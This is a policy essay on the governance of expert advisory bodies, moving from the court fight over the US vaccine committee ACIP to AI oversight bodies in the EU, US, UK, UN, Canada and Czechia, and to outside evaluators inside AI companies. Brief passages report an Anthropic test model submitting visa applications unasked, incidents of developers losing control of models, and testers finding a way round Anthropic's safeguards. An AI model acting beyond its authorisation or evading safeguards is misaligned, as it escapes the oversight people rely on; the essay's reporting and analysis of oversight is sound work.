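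The committee has even more power over Vaccines for Children, a programme that gives free vaccines to children whose families might not be able to afford them. Under CDC's *Amendment to the Charter of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, ACIP draws up the programme's list and the health secretary "shall use" it when buying vaccines. ACIP's votes on the list therefore have much the same effect as a regulator's rule. About 40 million children are eligible for the programme, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*.

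The government told the court that the CDC's vaccine schedule was only a recommendation, which states were free to ignore. Murphy replied that the schedule determined what insurers had to pay for and affected doctors' legal liability. Kennedy himself had warned doctors in August 2025 that they would not be shielded from lawsuits over vaccine injuries if their advice departed from the CDC's list.

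The government also argued that a court had nothing to review because Kennedy has a general power to advise the states on public health. Murphy asked whether that would still be true if the CDC encouraged people to catch measles. The government's lawyer said it would, but Murphy rejected the argument.

In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting ACIP, even though Kennedy had by then chosen all the committee's members. Murphy also held that the CDC must at least consider ACIP's recommendations before changing the schedule, because the laws that mention the committee would otherwise make no sense.

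### Why the judge found the committee unbalanced

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), ACIP's membership had to suit its function. Murphy used the committee's charter to work out what its members needed to know. Under the charter, members should be knowledgeable about immunisation and public health, and have expertise in using vaccines, researching them or assessing their safety and effectiveness.

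Murphy found that "even under the most generous reading" only six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of those six had joined after the medical groups filed their motion, and Murphy simply assumed that they were qualified. On that reading, only four of the 13 members whose appointments were in dispute had meaningful vaccine experience.

The court could find no relevant experience for six of the other nine: a pharmacist, an obstetrician, a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon. The other three had some, but not enough. One was a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both within months of his appointment. Another was a biochemist, Robert Malone, whose work on mRNA technology was more than 30 years old. The third was an epidemiologist with 115 publications and long experience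 of tuberculosis, but no demonstrated expertise in vaccines.

The government argued that every member had an advanced degree and that together they had wide clinical and research experience. But it relied on the short biographies on ACIP's website and did not show how each member's experience related to vaccines. Murphy answered that ACIP was "not just a committee of doctors", though he accepted that fuller evidence might show that some members were better qualified than they appeared.

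Murphy also looked at how Kennedy had chosen the new members. The department's own plan for keeping the committee balanced called for a wide search, letters of recommendation and a detailed review of candidates, which normally took about two years. Kennedy announced the first new members less than four months after taking office, and the department had not published the usual call for nominations. It gave no reason for departing from its procedures, which Murphy treated as strong evidence that it had given little consideration to balance.

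Like the members he suspended, Murphy is not a vaccine scientist. He compared their careers with a written standard and asked whether officials had followed their own rules, so he did not have to decide whether the members' views on vaccines were right. Courts can do the same for any technical committee that has a written standard for its members.

Murphy wrote that a committee of non-experts cannot represent a fair balance of views within the scientific community, because its members are not part of that community. This argument is open to question, since FACA refers to "points of view" without saying that only scientists' views count. Taken literally, the argument could help a government keep critics off an AI committee because they had never trained a model. The ruling doesn't depend on it, however, because the charter called for knowledge of vaccines and most of the members lacked that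 knowledge.

The court did not decide whether the members' inexperience had led them to bad advice. The new committee held three contested votes in 2025. In one, in December, it voted 8–3 to stop recommending a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, and to leave the choice to parents when the mother had tested negative. Kevin Ault, a former ACIP member, told CIDRAP that the committee had focused on one study and neglected dozens of others. That is a mistake one would expect from newcomers, but Ault was associated with the earlier committee, and a few votes are not enough to show whether the cause was inexperience or a settled opinion about vaccines.

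Murphy's order was preliminary, based on his finding that the medical groups were likely to win. He suspended all 13 appointments, including those of the four members who had passed, because he thought the selection process had tainted the whole committee. He also suspended the committee's votes and the January schedule. He refused the medical groups' request to forbid the committee to meet. He also refused the government's request to remove only as many members as balance required, saying that picking out individual members would amount to choosing the committee himself.

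### A new charter

In April 2026 the department changed the standard for members by issuing a charter that added knowledge of "recovery from serious vaccine injuries" to the experience it wanted among them, according to HealthDay's *New rules may allow broader picks for CDC vaccine panel* (2026). It then had to withdraw the renewal because it had missed a deadline for notifying the public. The charter lapsed as a result, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), so the CDC had to establish the committee again.

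The version of the charter that CIDRAP reported in June no longer requires each member to have expertise in vaccines. Members must instead "collectively represent a balanced range of scientific, clinical, and public health expertise". Jake Scott, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, called this "retrofitting the rules to fit the people who failed them". The department said the new charter clarified the committee's role and kept its mission of reviewing scientific evidence.

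Collective expertise is a reasonable standard, since few people know everything a committee needs, but it is much harder to enforce because a court can no longer check members one by one. The new wording might not allow the suspended members to return, however. Under government-wide rules, a committee needing technical expertise should still include people with relevant qualifications and experience, and FACA still requires a balance suited to the committee's function.

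### The appeal

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 ACIP members, so the rulings on the January schedule and the committee's votes remain in force whoever wins the appeal. On 6 October 2026 the government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, told the appeals court in Boston that ACIP could not meet because a court might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

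The judges seemed more troubled by Murphy's remedy than by his view of the members. David Barron, the chief judge, said it was hard to know "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", according to the Cyprus Mail. This matters because American courts only hear cases from people injured by the disputed action, a requirement called standing. Murphy had reasoned that an unbalanced committee injures those with a direct interest in its work, including the doctors who have to follow its advice. He had also found that the doctors faced unpaid extra work, but said it was a close question whether their harm was irreparable.

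*The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, gives a fuller account of the hearing. Robert Malone is one of the 13 suspended members, so the commentary is partisan, but it quotes the transcript. Judge William Kayatta asked the medical groups' lawyer, Andrew Pincus, to imagine that the suspended members met and adopted exactly the recommendation the groups wanted. Pincus said the groups would still have been injured, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

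Barron also pointed out that the law Murphy had used lets a court "postpone the effective date" of an agency's action, but these appointments had already taken effect. Pincus conceded that the provision was a difficult fit and suggested other sources of authority. Judge Joshua Dunlap asked whether Murphy had judged the committee's overall balance or only the qualifications of individuals. These doubts came from appointees of both parties, since President Obama appointed Barron and Kayatta and President Trump appointed Dunlap.

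The court did not rule that day and apparently still had not by early December. If it reverses Murphy because the plaintiffs lacked standing or because he chose the wrong remedy, it will leave open whether the committee was fairly balanced. Such a decision would also make the fair-balance rule harder to enforce against other committees, because a group with a good complaint about a committee's members could still be unable to get them removed.

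### What patients pay while the committee is frozen

The court's order left ACIP with only two members whose appointments were not suspended, too few to hold a vote. The committee has not met since December 2025. Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a commentary sympathetic to Kennedy's aims, counted three cancelled meetings by mid-November and gave the next meeting date as late February 2027. The CDC asked for nominations on 30 October, but Kennedy had not seated replacements by early December.

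Older recommendations still apply, so most people can get their usual vaccines free, but people who want new ones may have to pay. The Food and Drug Administration approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine in August 2026 for adults aged 50 and over. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, covers it because Congress wrote flu vaccine coverage into law. Private insurers do not have to cover it without a recommendation from ACIP, and some patients have paid for it themselves, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Medicare pays about $171 a dose, which gives an idea of the price.

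People between 50 and 64 are the most exposed, because most are too young for Medicare. They can still get a standard flu vaccine free. In some states pharmacists may give only the vaccines that ACIP recommends, so a patient may also have to visit a doctor. The delay will outlast the court case, because insurers have at least a year to start covering a newly recommended vaccine. If a rebuilt committee votes in 2027, most plans will not have to pay until January 2029.

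Congress gave the vaccine committee's advice legal force but did not provide for times when the committee was not operating, which leaves patients without coverage. Anyone designing an AI body also has to choose what happens when the body does not act. Under OpenAI's plan for frontier models, a developer could release a model if the government's testers missed their deadline, so an idle body would leave the public without protection.

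### The Environmental Protection Agency's committees

Officials had cleared out scientific committees before Kennedy did. *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone) describes how in 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, removed the members of the agency's Science Advisory Board and its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and appointed new ones. Advisers from the first Trump administration sued, arguing that the new committees were not fairly balanced, and a federal district court rejected their claims. In 2025 the second Trump administration removed Biden's advisers and began to rebuild both committees.

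Malone and Malone ask why a court froze ACIP when the EPA's committees survived. Part of the answer is that Murphy objected to the replacements' qualifications and to how Kennedy had selected them. He did not rule against the dismissals, and he reinstated none of the 17 former members. In 2020, in another dispute about the EPA's advisers, the Boston appeals court had held that FACA requires agencies to keep a fair balance on their committees, but accepted that many balances could be fair.

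The cases suggest that FACA does little to stop a new administration from appointing advisers with different opinions, so long as they know the subject. An AI committee could change its outlook completely after each election without breaking this rule. The rule is more useful against an official who appoints people with the wrong expertise, though only if the appeals court leaves some way of enforcing it.

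### Which seats need specialists

The ruling is compatible with having lay members. The charter that Murphy applied also required at least one person who understood consumers' perspectives or the social side of vaccination. CDC's *ACIP Committee Members March 1, 2024* listed 14 specialists and one consumer representative, and Murphy did not criticise this mix. The government-wide rules he cited also refer to "professional or personal qualifications", which leaves room for someone whose knowledge comes from experience, such as a patient.

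The problem was that experts from other fields held most of the seats that the charter intended for specialists. Any one of them might have been a good addition. The children's heart specialist, for example, had a doctorate on the mechanisms of heart inflammation, a rare but recognised side effect of mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, and the charter's test probably undervalued that knowledge. But a committee also needs people who can judge the rest of the evidence, and a heart specialist surrounded by other newcomers has nobody to correct a mistake about trial design or disease spread.

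How many specialists a body needs depends on its job. A non-specialist majority suits Britain's embryology authority, which decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it suited the Cambridge board, which had one local question to answer. ACIP has to set vaccine doses and the intervals between them for a whole country, and a majority new to vaccines is poorly qualified to do that. An AI panel that checks whether a test really measures a model's ability to help with a cyberattack would also need mostly specialists.

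Whoever sets up an AI panel should therefore specify which seats are for specialists and in which subjects. These requirements are safer in a statute than in a charter. Kennedy's department rewrote ACIP's requirements within about three months of losing in court, whereas a British minister would need Parliament to change the embryology authority's. Panels that AI companies set up for themselves would have neither protection. FACA does not cover them, so a company could appoint people who knew nothing about AI and nobody could challenge the panel's balance under the Act.

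## What can today's public AI bodies do?

The main public bodies that advise on AI have nothing like the power of the vaccine committee, whose power comes from other laws that Congress wrote to rely on its recommendations. The European Union has, however, given one advisory panel a formal way to prompt an investigation. In the United States, the strongest action against an AI company came from the Commerce Department, which used trade law in June 2026 to take two models off the market.

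### The European Union's Office, Panel and Forum

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, binding powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a model, and require the developer to change it or take it off the European market. Under the Act as passed, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules.

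Developers may release a model without the Office's approval, and the Office then has to find a reason to step in. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk", the same threshold that Anthropic proposed for American testing. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide to the law.

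The Scientific Panel helps the Office to notice dangerous models. The European Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 and describes them all as AI experts. Most are academics, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society. While they serve, members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees of AI developers are eligible, and the panel includes Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI.

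The panel can formally alert the Office to a risk under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and it can do so without being asked. This "qualified alert" needs the votes of a majority of all the members, which is 31 if every seat is filled. They need only have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk or meets the test for systemic risk. The Office must decide within two weeks whether to demand information, test the model or require changes. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

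An alert therefore requires the Office to make a decision but not to act against the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The Act's introduction uses stronger wording, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a recital only explains a law's purpose and cannot override an article.

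Even the duty to decide has gaps. The Office can ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks start only when that information arrives. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons for refusing the panel's request for a developer's documents, but not for closing an alert. So the Office could reject the panel's warning that a model is dangerous without explaining why, whereas the US Secretary of Transportation must answer every recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in writing.

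The panel cannot itself make a developer hand over records. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the Office to demand them, and the Office decides whether the demand is necessary and proportionate. Only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task may see the documents, so the other members might have to rely partly on their colleagues' account when they vote on an alert.

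The panel also depends on the Office for staff, since the Office runs its secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. Members are paid only for tasks the Office has requested, so any alert they prepare on their own initiative is unpaid work.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. The Commission's website had no mention of an alert in early November, though an alert could contain trade secrets that the Commission would not publish.

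The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel. The Forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity also have permanent places, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Forum advises on matters such as technical standards but cannot issue alerts. The EU has thus kept its technical reviewers separate from groups with a stake in the result. This prevents lobbyists from voting on whether a model is dangerous, but it also denies civil society groups a vote. A forum of 174 people will find it hard to question witnesses as closely as the nine residents of Cambridge did.

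### The American science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists of volunteers from outside the federal government. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members and two co-chairs, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, and leaves room for more. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip-maker Nvidia. Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) points out that almost all are current or former heads of technology companies and that university scientists are nearly absent. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, reports in *Trump Announces New Members to PCAST* that none has experience in social or behavioural science.

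At least four of these 13 people are better known for nuclear power, fusion, quantum computing or cryptocurrency than for AI. But technology executives and investors may well share a dislike of new rules whatever their companies make.

In October 2026 the administration asked the council for a report on the risks of AI, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, the misuse of biology, and "model control and accountability". Zuckerberg and Huang had signed the administration's safety accord for their companies a few weeks earlier, so the council will be assessing risks that come partly from its own members' businesses. The members know a lot about the subject, but if the council plays down a risk, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it did so because of the evidence or its members' interests.

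The council probably falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), so the President would have a year to respond if it publishes its report. The Act's fair-balance rule probably applies too, but anyone who sued over the council's membership would face the same questions about standing that the appeals court raised in the vaccine case.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The council is writing the report for the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump announced it on 4 October, and its charter, adopted on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on 12 February 2027, though the administration could extend the task force's work or pass it to an agency, according to the Hindustan Times'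 *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is its chairman. The three vice-chairs are Emil Michael, a senior defence official; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, take part from outside the government.

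The task force gives advice, but its leaders run agencies with much greater powers. The FTC, for example, can sue companies for deceiving consumers. In October, the leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". They did not say what the penalty would be, but their agencies' powers gave the companies some reason to listen. The first incident the leaders dealt with involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

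A month later, at a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News. Leniency and punishment can fit together, since a company is more likely to report promptly if it expects punishment for hiding an incident and protection for admitting one. But neither has the force of a legal duty to report. The task force is still writing the reporting standards, and its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

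### The accord and its outside auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, relies on companies to check themselves. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection:

1. Controls inside the company to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
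2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company hires its own auditor, and the companies meet to agree on standards. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with a weak auditor.

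CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates with the task force on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. These dates are the accord's clearest effect so far, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor.

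Trump has called the accord "morally binding", meaning that it creates no legal duties. It might still have legal effects, because American consumer-protection law bans deceptive claims and the FTC could have a case against a company that falsely told the public it followed the accord. Kupor has also suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to check compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would bring the accord closer to regulation, but Kupor raised the idea in an interview and the companies have not agreed to it.

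### Voluntary testing and the export controls of June 2026

The accord followed a summer in which the government had shown what it could do to a company without a new law. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

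Taking part is voluntary, but the government decides which models the scheme covers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that this decision falls to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems. The NSA uses a secret benchmark. A developer can ask whether its model is likely to be covered but cannot run the test itself. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology publisher heise, calls the developers "voluntold".

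On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from other countries, and they restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. They do not set out what tests a model must pass before release.

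An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a website on national security law, and the Foundation for American Innovation both described the result as a de facto licensing system. This seems right for the few companies at the frontier. No law requires them to submit a model for testing, but they now know that the government can take a model off the market within days. They have to consider that when deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme, even if no official mentions it.

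The label "voluntary" is therefore misleading. But a request puts pressure on a company only if the company thinks the government would act. A small developer whose models don't interest the NSA can safely ignore the June order. The pressure could also fade if the administration lost interest or if a court ruled that it had misused export controls. By contrast, the EU panel's alert procedure has a firm legal basis, but an alert may lead only to a decision to close it.

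### The American and British testing centres

CAISI, the US government's testing office, has the most relevant technical skill of any American office but little part in these decisions. Its budget is $10 million a year. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months.

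Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings the industry dislikes, while others think the centre might gain influence and money, and both could happen. But without published results, outsiders would be unable to compare the centre's findings with the White House's decisions, which they could do when the Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab.

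Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money. It grew out of a change of approach in 2023, when the government let its AI Council lapse. The Council had advised ministers since 2019 on subjects from defence to skills, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Council* credits it with a key role in the national AI strategy and a policy paper on regulation. When members' fixed terms of up to three years ended, the department instead announced a wider pool of expert advisers and a new taskforce for AI safety research, which became the institute.

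The institute cannot license a model or order a company to change one, and it tests unreleased models only with their developers' agreement. But it can persuade developers to make changes by finding faults they have missed. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had restructured its models' safeguards because British and American government testers had found a way round them. The AI Council could advise on policy, but it had no laboratory to test companies' safeguards.

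### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a risk but not tell governments what to do about it.

The panel also issued a brief in September 2026. Governments and companies do not have to reply to its work. It also cannot demand a developer's records, so it will usually know less about the newest models than the British institute does. Its advantage is that its members come from many countries. If the United States and China ever negotiate limits on AI, they may find it easier to start from a description of the risks that neither of them wrote.

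### Canada's four councils

Canada divides its AI advice among councils by subject, much as the R Street Institute once proposed for the United States. In October 2026 the government announced a council to advise across all departments, and Prime Minister Mark Carney was to play "an active role" in setting its agenda (Karadeglija (2026), in *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*). Its members include experts in economics and business, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. An older council gives the innovation minister more technical advice, and two others cover labour and culture.

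The culture council has 14 members from industry, academia, Indigenous governance and civil society, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. They include people from music publishing, media production, minority-language journalism and an AI research institute. Such members can judge AI's effects on musicians better than most computer scientists could.

All four councils only advise. A question such as whether a company that trains a model on songs should pay the songwriters could reasonably go to the culture council, the labour council or the Prime Minister's council. If they disagreed, the government could choose the answer it liked best. Carney's involvement should mean that someone senior reads the new council's advice, but because he helps to set its agenda, the council is less likely to raise subjects he would rather avoid.

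### A council and a regulator on the same day in Prague

On the same day in autumn 2026, the Czech government set up an advisory council on AI and approved a bill to create a regulator, according to Lupa.cz, a Czech technology news site. The Prime Minister chairs the council, which is meant to coordinate the national AI strategy and prepare proposals for major decisions. Its unpaid members include the rector of the Czech Technical University, the head of a European project to build open language models, and several company founders. They can take suggestions directly to ministers or the Prime Minister.

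The bill, which parliament has yet to pass, would make the Czech Telecommunication Office the main enforcer of the EU's AI rules, with the central bank and the data-protection office responsible for certain areas. The telecommunication office has had an AI department since September, led by a former manager at the national industry federation. She will know the companies well, which should help her supervise them but is also a common cause of regulatory capture.

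The council will mostly advise on how to use and promote AI, while the regulator will enforce existing EU rules. The AI Office in Brussels will still oversee general-purpose models. If Czech officials lack the expertise for a case, they can ask the EU's Scientific Panel for help, and the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the panel should give it. A small country can therefore have a regulator without hiring every kind of specialist.

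### Powers, members and effects

The table gives each body's highest step on the ladder of powers, from 1 (advising when asked) to 7 (licensing, stopping or fining).

| Body | Highest rung | Members from outside AI | One documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 7: stop or fine | Staff; share not published | Enforcement powers date only from August 2026 |
| EU Scientific Panel | 5: Office must decide on an alert | All 60 appointed as AI experts | Special meeting on loss-of-control incidents |
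| EU Advisory Forum | 1: advise when asked | Share of 174 not published | None reported |
| US science council | 5: President must answer a public report | At least 4 of 13 | None yet; AI risk report in progress |
| US task force | 2: advise on its own initiative | Mostly government officials | Six companies agreed dates for hiring auditors |
| US Commerce Department (export controls) | 7: stop | Staff; share not published | Two Anthropic models withdrawn from 12 June to 1 July 2026 |
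| US testing centre (formerly CAISI) | 2: advise on its own initiative | Staff; share not published | Tested Anthropic's model before the withdrawal, with little apparent influence |
| UK AI Security Institute | 3: publish | Staff; share not published | Helped to prompt Anthropic to restructure its safeguards |
| UK AI Council (2019–2023) | 1: advise when asked | Share not published | Contributed to the national AI strategy |
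| UN scientific panel | 3: publish | Share of 40 not published | Brief issued in September 2026 |
| Canada's four councils | 1: advise when asked | At least 3 of 14 on the culture council | None reported |
| Czech government council | 2: advise on its own initiative | Share not published | None yet |
| Czech Telecommunication Office | 7: enforce EU rules, if parliament agrees | Staff; share not published | New AI department set up |

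## What have outsiders inside AI companies been able to do?

Most public AI bodies see only what companies choose to show them, so some of the closest outside scrutiny of AI has come from people whom the companies let in. Since 2018, these arrangements have ranged from ethics boards to evaluators who work in a company's offices. Each time, the company has decided who comes in, what they see, what they may publish and whether they can stop anything.

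### Two ethics boards that could only advise

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to guide its work on AI, and dissolved it eight days later. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, blame the council's design. Google wanted only four meetings a year, did not pay the members, and left it unclear which projects they would examine and which executives would act on their advice. But the immediate trouble was over membership, as more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights. The two explanations are compatible, since Google had little reason to defend a council that had not yet met and nobody in the company relied on.

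Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its AI ethics board for longer and sometimes listened to it. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned within days. The public outcry and the resignations led Axon to pause the project, which the vote had not done. But members can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer internal critics.

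### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some binding power to an outside Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what people may post. The Board's members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, and few are engineers. Meta funds the Board through a separate trust. A user who has lost an appeal to Meta can ask the Board to take the case, and Meta can refer cases too. If the Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta may reject as long as it replies in public.

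*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a little below the 82% that the National Transportation Safety Board reports, and harder to interpret, because "in part" could cover almost any response and the Board is assessing responses to its own advice.

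The Oversight Board's binding power covers decisions about individual posts, which matter least to Meta. Meta still makes the final decision on policy, where one change can affect billions of posts. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them. An AI company that copied this arrangement might let outsiders overrule how it handled a single conversation but still decide by itself when to release a model.

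Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Oversight Board, argue that AI companies should adopt similar bodies that take specific decisions, publish their reasons and apply a standard the company can't rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. The Board uses international human rights law. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in the model, since its spread would raise the standing of their own institution, but they call the Board "far from perfect" and accept that moderating posts differs from governing AI.

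A lawyer can judge whether a post breaks a written rule, but judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid depends on tests that few lawyers could run or check. Human rights law also doesn't set a tolerable level of risk. A body like the Board would be better suited to judging whether a company had kept its own written promises, such as finishing certain tests before a release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

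The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect part of its board, but they do not review its decisions. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, the five trustees were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development organisations; Zach Robinson, who led an effective altruism charity; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Only Christiano was a specialist in the technology. Matheny and Christiano have since left, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025.

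Directors appointed by the Trust now hold a majority on the board, according to Yoshino and Lemos. On paper this makes the trustees more powerful than any other outsiders at an AI company, because a majority of directors can replace the chief executive. But the trustees cannot block a model's release themselves. They would have to choose directors willing to block it, or replace the ones who weren't, and by then the model might have been out for a long time.

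Yoshino and Lemos also complain that the Trust works in near-total secrecy. They note that its governing agreement was not public, that its trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders have a poorly understood power to override it. Under Anthropic's 2023 description, the trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company, so the short terms are less worrying than they look. The override is more serious, particularly because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and acquired investors who may care little about its mission.

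The trustees can now also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. They had not asked for one by about September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse in that headline might have prompted a request. They may have had good reasons to hold back, but they publish so little that nobody outside can tell whether they considered an audit and decided against it.

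### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Evaluators with this access are called embedded evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

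Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what was removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, though a person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had since become more open.

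Other evaluators got less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of three access tiers, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider more generous terms after the review, but for now it can suppress an outside opinion on one of the gravest risks its models pose.

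METR published its first large study of Anthropic's internal data on 5 November. Anthropic arranged the study before the embedded scheme and treats it as separate, according to a post by its co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers analysed the company's data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI's help with the research accounted for most of the speed-up.

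METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider without access to private data could hardly have made that criticism with authority.

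Anthropic gave METR access to evidence but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to say so, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Earlier that year, METR had examined four companies' internal AI agents for signs of misbehaviour. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Redaction was probably much heavier in November because the new study was about what makes Anthropic's models improve, which its rivals would like to know.

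McCandlish argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but without those details readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself said often had several plausible interpretations.

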